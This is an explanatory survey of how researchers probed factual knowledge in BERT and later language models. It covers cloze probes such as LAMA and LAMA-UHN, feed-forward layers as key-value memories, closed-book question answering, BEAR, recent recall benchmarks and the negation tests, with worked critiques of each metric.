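# Factual knowledge in BERT-era language models: cloze probes, feed-forward memories and knowledge neurons

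## Masked language models, transformer layers and what counts as a fact

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict words from the words around them. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, learned by restoring hidden words in passages from Wikipedia and books. Nobody labelled those passages as facts, but the hidden words in an encyclopedia often include birthplaces and capital cities, and in 2019 researchers began to ask whether BERT and similar models had learned such facts. At first they examined only the models' answers. Later they looked for the weights on which an answer depends, and that search led to methods for changing single facts in much larger models.

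### Filling a blank

Before BERT processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list of about 30,000 called the vocabulary. A common word such as "Paris" is one token, while a rare name becomes several. One token in the vocabulary, [MASK], marks a blank.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. They removed lists, tables and headers from the Wikipedia text, so anything BERT learned there about birthplaces came from prose. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. It replaces a picked token with [MASK] 80% of the time, replaces it with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. (If it always used [MASK], the model might learn to make predictions only where that symbol appears, and [MASK] never appears in the tasks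 people later use BERT for.) For every picked token, the model assigns a probability to the original token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average penalty.

The penalty works the same way whether the hidden word is "of" or "Florence". If BERT holds facts, it learned them because they helped it guess hidden words. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another, but that task plays little part in the debate over facts.

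The probabilities come from a single vector. At each position the network ends with a vector *h* of 768 numbers, and a matrix with one row per vocabulary token turns *h* into one score *s(w)* for each token *w*. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

BERT assigns some probability to every token at every blank. It cannot leave a blank empty, so it produces a full ranking of birthplaces even for a person whom no training text mentioned.

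### Masked and causal models

BERT is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. A causal language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, predicts the next token from the text before it. It computes the probability of a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This makes causal models naturally suited to generating text, unlike masked models.

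Masked and causal language models have similar architectures. A causal model blocks each position from drawing on later positions, and a masked model removes that block, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*. Without the block, next-word prediction is no longer a useful training task because the next word is already in the input, so BERT is trained to fill in blanks instead. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller of their two BERT models the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and the two designs are nearly identical apart from the block.

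Masked and causal models have to be probed for facts differently. In "Dante was born in [MASK] in the year 1265", BERT can use the year to fill the blank. A causal model such as GPT-2 can use only the words before the blank, "Dante was born in", so the prompt has to put the answer last. A causal model can also generate an answer several tokens long, whereas each [MASK] holds one token, and it is not obvious how to fill two blanks together for a two-token answer.

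In a causal model, nothing computed at the word "Dante" can depend on "was born in", because those words come later, whereas in BERT the vector at "Dante" may already reflect the whole sentence. Researchers later moved from BERT to GPT-type models while asking at which word and at which layer a fact enters the computation. Because of this difference, their answers for one kind of model do not necessarily hold for the other.

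### One transformer block

Both kinds of model are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. BERT first turns each token into a vector by adding three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position and which of two passages it belongs to. The summed vectors then pass through a stack of blocks that have the same structure but different weights. BERT-base has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 blocks and uses vectors of 1,024.

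Each block contains two layers. The attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of each position's query with the keys of all positions, scales the results and applies a softmax. The resulting weights determine how much of each position's value goes into the output. BERT-base does this in 12 parallel "heads" of width 64, and a fourth matrix combines the results. Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions, so anything the network computes at "Dante" has to pass through it to reach the blank.

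The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(xK^T)V

where *x* is the vector at one position and *K* and *V* are weight matrices. In BERT-base each has 3,072 rows of 768 numbers. The function *f* acts on each number separately. In the original transformer it replaces negative numbers with zero, and BERT uses a smoother function of similar shape. Row by row, the same formula reads

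FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each of the 3,072 terms belongs to one neuron. The neuron's activation, f(x·kᵢ), is a number that depends on how well the input aligns with the incoming weights kᵢ. The layer multiplies the outgoing weights vᵢ by this number and adds the result to its output. The letters stand for "key" and "value", but these are fixed weights, unlike the keys and values that attention computes for each sentence. Geva and colleagues chose the names because they regard the layer as a memory, an interpretation that is consistent with the algebra but not proved by it.

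Both layers add their output to the vector that came in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers below have added. This description is meant for GPT-type models and leaves out layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. In the newer arrangement, shown in *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the model normalizes only the copy that a layer takes as input. BERT follows the 2017 design and normalizes the stream itself after every addition, so its stream is a repeatedly rescaled sum. In BERT-base, the vector that produces "Florence" still carries contributions from 24 layers, 12 attention and 12 feed-forward.

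### Counting the parts

If the stream has width *d*, each of a block's four attention matrices has d² weights, for a total of 4d². BERT has 4d feed-forward neurons per layer, so the two feed-forward matrices each measure *d* by 4d and together have 8d² weights. For BERT-base, this gives the following counts.

| Part of BERT-base | Weights in one block | Weights in all 12 blocks | Share of 110 million |
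|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (4d²) | 2.4 million | 28.3 million | 26% |
| Feed-forward (8d²) | 4.7 million | 56.6 million | 51% |
| Token and position vectors | none | 23.4 million in total | 21% |

Constant terms, normalization weights and rounding account for the rest. Geva and colleagues begin their paper by stating that feed-forward layers make up two thirds of a transformer's parameters. This is correct for the weights inside the blocks, where feed-forward layers hold 8 of every 12, but too high for BERT-base as a whole. The table of token vectors takes up a fifth of that model, which lowers the feed-forward share to about half. In BERT-large the share is 59%, because the blocks grow faster than the table.

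BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Claims that a fact depends on a few neurons in BERT-base refer to a few of these.

### Facts as triples

Researchers borrowed their notion of a fact from databases. A knowledge base stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), and can be queried with one slot left open, as in (Dante, born in, X). Wikidata is a large public example. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned such triples into cloze queries, sentences with a blank where the object should go, and used them to test BERT and other models. They called the collection of tests LAMA. They wrote one sentence pattern per relation and filled in the subjects. They used only single-token objects, to avoid the trouble with longer answers.

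Their main score is precision at one, or P@1. A query scores 1 if the model ranks the recorded object above every other candidate and 0 otherwise. The final figure averages the queries within each relation and then averages the relations, so each relation counts equally regardless of how many facts it has. If a subject has several correct objects, the scorer removes all but the one being tested from the ranking. P@10 gives credit if the recorded object ranks anywhere in the top ten.

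P@1 is a blunt measure because it counts only the model's top prediction. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", BERT-large gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, with Naples, Milan and Bologna close behind. The correct answer is Florence, but Rome ranked first, so the query scored zero. For the political party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian, the model ranked "Labour" first and the recorded answer, "Labor", fifth. This also scored zero, as "Conservative" would have, though "Labour" is arguably less wrong. A correct top prediction can be hard to interpret too. All five candidates for Conti's birthplace are Italian cities, and his name alone is enough to suggest Italy. If Florence had ranked just above Rome, the query would have scored 1, but it would be hard to say what this showed about BERT's knowledge of Conti in particular.

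### Three claims that travel together

Writers on this subject often slide between these claims:

- The model gives the right answer.
- The model knows the fact.
- The fact sits at an identifiable place in the network.

Running a query shows whether the model gives the right answer, but only for that wording. P@1 averages such results over many queries.

Knowing is harder to define. Petroni and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in sentences that express the fact. But they also warn that BERT's good results do "not mean it does so for the right reasons", because the model may only have learned which subjects and objects tend to occur together. The warning makes sense only if knowing takes more than answering correctly. In ordinary usage, someone who knows where Dante was born gives the same answer when the question is reworded, does not give it for every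 medieval Italian, and can usually also say which country he was born in. A single cloze query tests none of this. A hypothetical model that answers "Paris" whenever a French name comes up would correctly say where the composer Adolphe Adam died, and would get the same P@1 score on that query as a model with better grounds for its answer.

A claim about where a model stores a fact needs evidence from inside the network. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) adopts Petroni and colleagues' definition of knowing, with examples such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]", and tries to find the particular neurons that express the fact. Its starting hypothesis is that feed-forward layers store facts. Correct answers alone could not confirm this, because a model with its facts spread across every weight might answer just as well. The usual test is to change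 something inside the network and see what happens to the answer, but a neuron that affects the answer may only pass on a fact that other parts of the network supply. Finding a location also doesn't settle whether the model knows anything. An experimenter might find a link between "Dante" and "Florence" that works just as strongly when the sentence is about where Dante died, which was Ravenna.

### Four views

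On the knowledge-base view, a model like BERT holds enough facts after its ordinary training that people can query it much as they query a database. On the association view, its correct answers come from regularities of wording, such as which names and places often appear together. On the memory view, facts are stored in the feed-forward layers, where a neuron's incoming weights match a pattern in the text and its outgoing weights favour an answer. On the distributed view, recall depends on many layers working together, attention included, and no small set of neurons contains a fact. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone who thinks that feed-forward weights store only word associations holds both the memory view and the association view. Even Geva and colleagues, whose title uses the word "memories", found hundreds of neurons active in each layer on a typical input.

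## The view that a language model can serve as a knowledge base

Engineers building a knowledge base from text start with a schema, a fixed list of relations to include. They then run a chain of programs that find names in the documents, work out which names and pronouns refer to the same thing, match each one to a database entry and decide whether a sentence states one of the listed relations. Many of these programs need hand-labelled training examples, and errors made early in the chain carry through to the end. Petroni and colleagues proposed that a pretrained language model might make most of this work unnecessary. Nobody has to draw up a schema or label sentences. A user can ask about a new relation by writing a new sentence with a blank in it, and a developer can add knowledge by training the model on more text.

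"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" tested whether BERT could match a knowledge base that software had extracted from text. It concluded that models trained on ever larger collections of text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases of that kind. It did not suggest that BERT could match Wikidata, which supplied most of the recorded answers in the tests.

### From a triple to a score

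LAMA draws on four sources. Google-RE contributes 5,527 facts about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, which annotators extracted by hand from Wikipedia. T-REx, by far the largest source, contributes 34,039 Wikidata triples covering 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. ConceptNet, a collection of commonsense statements, contributes 11,458 facts such as "Ravens can fly", covering 16 relations. The last source is SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Petroni and colleagues picked 305 questions that make sense without the passage and rewrote them by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]".

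The templates for Google-RE and T-REx are sentence patterns like "[S] was born in [O]", where S is the subject and O is the object. For ConceptNet, the researchers took an existing sentence that contained both the subject and the object and hid the object.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" tested two sizes of BERT and four other models. ELMo, an older design, had a vocabulary of about 800,000 entries, compared with BERT's 30,000. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong answers that might outrank the right one, so the paper limited every model to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes every fact with a long or unusual answer, a restriction that a database doesn't have.

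T-REx includes the fact that Kenya has diplomatic relations with Uganda, which a template turns into "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with [MASK]". BERT-large gave India a probability of about 5%, Uganda 4%, and Tanzania, China and Pakistan about 3% each. Kenya has relations with many countries, including India. If the data also list India, the scorer removes it from the ranking, Uganda moves up to first place and the query scores 1. Otherwise, BERT scores 0 for a true answer. The T-REx score is an equally weighted average over 41 relations, of which diplomatic relations is one.

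### BERT against a relation extractor

The table gives P@1 as a percentage. The last column shows the score for always answering with a relation's most common object, regardless of the subject.

| Source | BERT-large | Comparison system | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 32.3 | 33.8 (relation extractor with oracle) | 22.0 |
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 7.6 (relation extractor with oracle) | 4.4 |
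| ConceptNet | 19.2 | none | 4.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 37.5 (DrQA) | none |

The relation extractor was a 2017 neural network that its developers had trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled with Wikidata relations. Petroni and colleagues ran it on the sentences known to express the test facts and built a knowledge base from its output. When it matched names to database entries by comparing spellings, it scored only 6.1 on T-REx and 1.2 on Google-RE. The version in the table used an "oracle" for the matching. If the extractor found any triple with the right relation in a sentence, the oracle linked it to the right subject and object, even if the extractor had picked out the wrong ones.

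BERT came within 1.5 points of this heavily assisted system on T-REx and beat it on Google-RE, with no sentence to read from. This is the paper's best evidence for the knowledge-base view. BERT had probably processed most of the same sentences during training, since they come from Wikipedia, but the extractor processed them at test time. To test whether BERT was ahead only because it had processed more text, Petroni and colleagues gave the extractor about 100 million more words of Wikipedia, and its performance hardly changed.

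Still, both systems failed on about two thirds of the T-REx queries. Their nearly equal scores reflect how hard it was to extract facts automatically in 2019, and neither would have been much use as a reference work. On Google-RE, BERT-large got 16.1% of birthplaces and 14.0% of places of death right, but only 1.4% of birth dates. Always answering with the most common year would have scored 1.9% on birth dates.

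DrQA, the comparison system for SQuAD, searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and picks an answer out of them. It got about 114 of the 305 questions right, and BERT-large got about 53. Petroni and colleagues drew attention to P@10, which counts a question as correct if the right answer is among the system's top ten. The gap was narrower on this measure, with DrQA at 63.5% and BERT-large at 57.1%. BERT-large's score is impressive for a system without any search or training on questions, though people who ask a question usually want a single answer.

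BERT's errors were often reasonable. For Joe Cocker's record label, its top five answers were all labels, with the recorded answer, Capitol, in fourth place. BERT was also more often right when it gave its top answer a high probability, so a user could discard low-probability answers. To test how much the wording mattered, Petroni and colleagues took up to 100 facts per relation and hid the object in ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact. The rank of the right answer varied less for both sizes of BERT than for most other models, but BERT had probably seen many of those sentences in training.

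Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, took the idea of a knowledge base literally and built a graph of facts for BERT and each of two related models. They had each model fill in the blanks in LAMA's sentences, then extracted triples from the completed sentences. They used the graphs to compare models and stages of training rather than to look up facts. Everything in the graphs except the missing words came from LAMA's sentences.

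### What the commonest answer scores

BERT's score of 32.3 on T-REx looks less impressive next to the 22.0 from always giving the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the subject. The comparison is slightly unfair to BERT, because the baseline takes its frequencies from the test answers, which BERT did not have. The difference between the scores also doesn't measure how many facts BERT knows, because BERT and the baseline may be right about different facts. The scores for each type of relation show where BERT gained its lead.

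| Type of relation | Relations | BERT-large | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| N-to-1 | 23 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| N-to-M | 16 | 24.3 | 22.0 |

In a one-to-one relation, such as "capital of", each object belongs to one subject, so giving the same answer for every subject is almost always wrong. In an N-to-1 relation, such as "native language", many subjects share an object. In an N-to-M relation, such as "shares a border with", a subject can also have several objects.

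BERT-large did very well on one-to-one relations, but there are only two of them, with 937 facts in total. Because LAMA gives every relation equal weight, those two account for about 3.5 of the 10.3 points by which BERT beat a baseline that ignores the subject. Without them, BERT would score 30.1 and the baseline 23.1. On the 16 N-to-M relations, BERT led by only 2.3 points.

Some of the baseline's strength comes from how T-REx sampled Wikidata. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) found in *BEAR* that Antarctica is the recorded answer for 72% of the facts about which continent a place is on, because the sample includes many small islands and other features near the South Pole. BERT-large correctly placed the Bailey Peninsula in Antarctica, but a program that ignored the name and always answered "Antarctica" would also have been correct.

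### Whether the score is a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues wrote a single template for each relation and found that other wordings could give better or worse results. They argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. They compared using a single template to querying a database that stores a relation under the name "works-For". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing back, even if the database contains the fact.

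Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, found some support for this. Without changing BERT's weights, they put completed sentences about other subjects before the query. With ten such examples, chosen for their similarity to the query's subject, BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.5 to 44.8.

Adolphs and colleagues gave BERT-large the query "Rodmarton is a [MASK]". Rodmarton is a village in England, but the model's top answer was "farmer", at 3.9%. When they put a sentence about an airport before the query, the top answers changed to "town" and "village", at 17% and 15%. They concluded that BERT did contain the fact that Rodmarton is a village and that the bare template had failed to retrieve it. That may be right, but the airport sentence also suggests that the answer should be a kind of place, and "Rodmarton" sounds like an English village. When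 they used "Nantmor is a village" as the example instead, the probability of "village" rose to 75.5%, but that example contains the answer.

The relation that gained most was religious affiliation. Its recorded answers are nouns such as "Christianity", while the template calls for an adjective such as "Christian", so the original score had penalized BERT for grammar. This is the sort of error that the lower-bound argument predicts. Yet the same examples lowered BERT-large's score from 74.5 to 68.7 on one-to-one relations and from 10.5 to 7.0 on Google-RE. (Whether better prompts bring out facts or supply them became a research question of its own.)

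The lower-bound argument allows for poor templates that hide facts the model has learned, but it assumes that every correct answer reflects a fact the model knows. Petroni and colleagues questioned this assumption themselves, warning that BERT might rely on which subjects and objects tend to occur together. Some of their measurements fit the warning. BERT-large did better on facts whose objects appeared often in its training text. More frequent mentions of the subject did not help, though they should have if the model had mainly learned about particular people and places. BERT-large also did better when the subject and object words had similar vectors, which usually means that the words occur in similar contexts.

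These are only correlations, and frequent objects may be easier to predict. But if some correct answers come from association, LAMA can underestimate how many facts BERT produces with the best wording and overestimate how many count as knowledge in any stricter sense. To test for association, later researchers used negated queries, misleading words placed before the query, and LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA that excludes subjects whose names reveal the answer.

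### Questions without a book

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Question-answering systems at the time usually searched a collection of documents first. Roberts and colleagues gave the model only the question, a task they called closed-book question answering.

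"How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?" used T5, a transformer that learns to restore missing stretches of text. T5 writes its output token by token, so its answers can have any length. The study fine-tuned T5, or trained it further, on pairs of questions and answers. The questions were web searches from Natural Questions and WebQuestions and quiz questions from TriviaQA. Accuracy on held-out questions usually levelled off after a few hundred steps, which suggests that T5 was mostly learning how to answer and had picked up the facts earlier. The scores are percentages of questions for which the output matched a recorded answer.

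| T5 model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11B with extra training | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Scores rose with every increase in size on all three sets. With 50 times as many parameters, T5 gained 21 points on TriviaQA but fewer than 7 on Natural Questions. The extra training in the last row used sentences from Wikipedia with only names and dates hidden. It added 10 points on TriviaQA without adding parameters, so the training task matters as well as the model's size. A variant of the largest model with the same extra training scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, slightly above the best system in the comparison that could look things up, but on Natural Questions it scored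 35.2, against 41.5 for the best such system.

Automatic scoring probably understated T5's accuracy. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 Natural Questions answers that had been marked wrong and judged only 62% of them to be wrong. In 20 cases T5 had worded a correct answer differently, in another 20 its correct answer was missing from the answer key, and 17 questions made no sense without a date or an article. Adjusting for these cases raised T5's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8.

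These results strengthen the knowledge-base view because they show that the approach works for ordinary questions and improves with scale. But Roberts and colleagues also listed ways in which T5 falls short of a database. It generates plausible but made-up answers when its confidence is low, and unlike an open-book system, it cannot identify the source of an answer. Its developers cannot be sure that training will teach it a given fact, and they have no direct way to correct or delete one afterwards.

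### A successor to LAMA

LAMA's restriction to single tokens became a bigger problem as researchers compared more models. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 United Nations member countries and found that one version of BERT splits 32% of them into several tokens, while RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with another tokenizer, splits 88%. A test for both models must exclude every name that either of them splits. Wiland and colleagues also objected that LAMA counts "Denmark" as wrong when the recorded answer for a country bordering Germany is "Poland". According to Petroni and colleagues, the scorer removes other correct answers if the data list them, so the objection holds only where the data are incomplete or a later user of LAMA skipped that step.

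The BEAR test has 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, and a list of possible answers. For the capital of Uganda, the program writes out "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and so on, and checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true sentence. This works for answers of any length. A causal model assigns a probability to any whole sentence. For a masked model, the program hides one token at a time and multiplies the probabilities. If a word consists of several tokens, the program also hides the later tokens in that word, because they would make the earlier ones easier to predict.

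Within each relation, every possible answer is correct equally often, so a model cannot raise its score by always favoring one answer. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names contain the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for products made by Apple, and preferred subjects that people look up often. Random guessing scores 4.7%.

| Model | Type | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
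| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.4% |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 19.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | causal | 355 million | 19.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | causal | 1.6 billion | 26.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | causal | 7 billion | 62.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | causal | 13 billion | 66.9% |

BERT-large scored about four times chance on BEAR, a test on which repeating the most common answer doesn't raise the score. It had therefore learned something that connects particular subjects with particular objects, though BEAR doesn't show what that is. Masked models did slightly better than causal models of similar size, but much larger, later causal models did far better than either. BERT was also sensitive to wording. On one relation about capitals, BERT-base's accuracy fell by about 80% when the template said "governmental seat" instead of "capital", while the Llama 2 models showed no drop. BEAR is easier than LAMA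 in one way, because the model only has to choose from at most 60 answers.

### Factual recall in 2025 and 2026

For the newest models, researchers have mostly gone back to open questions that models must answer without a search engine. The older question sets no longer separate strong models, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, count TriviaQA and Natural Questions among these. Their test has 1,000 questions, including which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree and how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in 2017–18. They selected these from 4,326 questions that OpenAI published in 2024, after removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when various Colombian towns were founded) and correcting errors in the answers.

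Models can now decline to answer, so the score has to take account of that. Haas and colleagues take the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right, and combine them with a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right scores 50%. If it gets the same 50 right and declines the rest, it scores 67%. On this measure, the best model in a 2025 comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6%.

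The research institute Epoch AI runs the same questions but counts only the share of correct answers. When given only the question, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. These differences make it hard to tell whether a model lacks a fact or is cautious about giving it. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction describing the test as a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes the test more like LAMA, where a model had to fill every blank.

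*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and penalized wrong guesses. It covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The net score runs from −100 to 100, with wrong answers canceling out correct ones and no penalty for declining to answer.

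In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which came out in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. When it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one only 11% of the time, and otherwise declined or answered in part. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

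These percentages do not estimate how much of the world's factual knowledge a model has, because the testers keep adjusting the difficulty. OpenAI chose its original questions because they were hard for GPT-4, and Haas and colleagues favoured ones that newer models got wrong. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, it dropped the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed.

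## The view that the answers come from surface association

These scores don't show how a model reached its correct answers. If BERT relied on regularities of wording, as the association view holds, it should do badly when a name is misleading. It should give much the same answer when "not" is inserted, since this reverses a sentence's meaning but barely changes its topic. Putting a stray word before the query should also bias the answer towards that word. Researchers tested BERT on all three predictions in 2019.

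### Names that give the answer away

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, compared BERT to a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, also a French actor. BERT-base gave these answers. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors.

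To measure how much such guesses contributed to LAMA scores, Poerner and colleagues deleted facts that a model could guess from the subject's name and called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". One filter deleted a fact if the answer appeared inside the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]". It removed 12% of all facts, but 81% of those about manufacturers.

A separate filter covers people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. It splits a name at the spaces and puts each part into a new query, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]." If BERT's top three guesses for any part include the answer to the original query, the filter deletes the fact. It removed 58% of the facts about native languages.

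BERT-large's average P@1 over T-REx and Google-RE fell from 30.6 to 24.6 after the first filter and to 23.0 after both. BERT-base's fell from 29.2 to 20.2. The effect varied greatly between relations, as these scores for BERT-large show.

| Relation | Facts in LAMA | Facts in LAMA-UHN | P@1 on LAMA | P@1 on LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 87.5 | 40.8 |
| Named after | 645 | 160 | 45.1 | 4.4 |
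| Native language | 977 | 415 | 78.2 | 58.6 |
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 2,937 | 2,451 | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| Capital | 703 | 534 | 67.0 | 57.5 |
| Capital of | 234 | 218 | 82.1 | 83.5 |

In *CoLAKE*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020) scored the two sources separately, using a somewhat smaller list of candidate words. BERT-base fell from 32.5 to 23.3 on T-REx and from 11.4 to 5.7 on Google-RE. RoBERTa-base started lower and lost a larger share of its score, falling from 24.7 to 17.0 on T-REx and from 5.3 to 2.2 on Google-RE.

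Judging from the figures, BERT-large answered about 93% of the deleted native-language questions correctly, compared with 59% of the rest. But the drop in accuracy doesn't show how many of those answers were lucky guesses, because a model can know a fact that is also easy to guess. BERT may have learned from Wikipedia that Jean Marais was French, and the filter would still delete the question because "Jean" is a French name.

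The remaining facts could also be harder, but a comparison by Poerner and colleagues suggests that BERT did worse mainly because the names no longer helped. They tested a version of BERT-base that receives, instead of the name, a single vector for the person or thing, derived from Wikipedia's text and links. On native languages, this version scored 85.8 before filtering and 81.9 after, while ordinary BERT-base fell from 72.2 to 45.8. The comparison isn't perfect, because the vectors may contain facts that BERT never learned.

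The filters lowered BERT-large's average score on the two one-to-one relations, both about capitals, only from 74.5 to 70.5. Neither the spelling of a country's name nor a tendency to give one common answer can explain that score. But BERT might have learned only that certain pairs of words, such as "France" and "Paris", often appear together. LAMA-UHN does not test for this, because a model that had learned only the pairing would still answer correctly.

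### Inserting "not"

A model that has learned only that "Plato" goes with "Platonism" should answer "Plato" whether a sentence affirms the connection or denies it. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested this with 42,867 negated versions of LAMA's queries. BERT-large completed both "Platonism is named after [MASK]" and "Platonism is not named after [MASK]" with "Plato", and the probability it gave "Plato" rose from about 22% to 79% with "not" added. It also completed both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly", at about 61% and 74% respectively.

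Kassner and Schütze assumed that a sentence and its negation should have different correct answers, and they measured the overlap in two ways. The simpler measure is the percentage of pairs with the same top answer. The other is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the full rankings of candidate words. If there are *n* candidates and a word moves *d* places from one ranking to the other, the correlation is

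ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), with the sum running over all the candidates.

Identical rankings give 1, or 100%, and unrelated rankings give about 0. BERT-large had these results.

| Source | Rank correlation | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 47.2% | 22.7% |
| T-REx, N-to-1 | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| T-REx, N-to-M | 88.9% | 54.2% |
| Google-RE, place of birth | 88.3% | 20.1% |
| ConceptNet | 88.6% | 31.3% |
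| SQuAD | 86.5% | 41.9% |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that pretrained models "poorly distinguish positive and negative sentences". The rank correlations are weak evidence for this. Suppose a model handles negation perfectly. When someone adds "not", it moves the correct answer from first place to last and leaves the other words in the same order. One word moves n − 1 places and the other n − 1 words move one place each, so Σd² = n(n − 1) and

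ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1).

With LAMA's roughly 21,000 candidates, this ideal model would have a correlation of 99.97%, well above BERT's 84.8%. A high correlation mostly shows that BERT correctly still ranks languages above colours when the query is about a language that someone does not speak.

After a reviewer questioned the measure, Kassner and Schütze compared BERT's rankings for pairs of affirmative queries with different subjects, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. For most relations, changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did, but the same would be true of an ideal model.

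The top answers are better evidence, but repeating an answer after "not" is a mistake only if the original answer was correct. A model that wrongly gives Rome as Conti's birthplace would be right that he was not born in Rome. BERT-large answered only about 34% of the N-to-1 queries correctly, so even if it repeated all of those answers, about 11 of the 45 points would still come from wrong answers, which make the negated sentences true.

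The 45.0% figure therefore shows that BERT often gave the same answer with and without "not", but it overstates how often this made the sentence false. BERT changed its top answer in more than half of the N-to-1 pairs, so "not" had some effect. One of the two ELMo models repeated its top answer 89.4% of the time. For "The capital of X is not [MASK]", BERT's top answers were words such as "listed", "known" and "mentioned". These sensible continuations probably explain the low correlation for one-to-one relations.

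### An artificial language with equal numbers of negations

Negated sentences are much rarer than affirmative ones in ordinary text, so BERT might have had too few examples to learn negation. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training a new BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. The language had ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad", and 200 subjects in ten groups of 20. All the subjects in a group had the same properties. If a subject was good, both "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true.

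For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained every true sentence, both affirmative and negated. For the others, it contained only one kind, and Kassner and Schütze kept the other kind for the test. To do well, the model had to learn from the complete sets that something good is not bad, and apply this to the other subjects.

Kassner and Schütze tested a model on affirmative and negated sentences. For both kinds, its accuracy was 0.9 on sentences from its training text and 0.2 on unseen ones. They also fine-tuned BERT on labelled examples to classify sentences as true or false, and its accuracy on unseen sentences was then 1.0.

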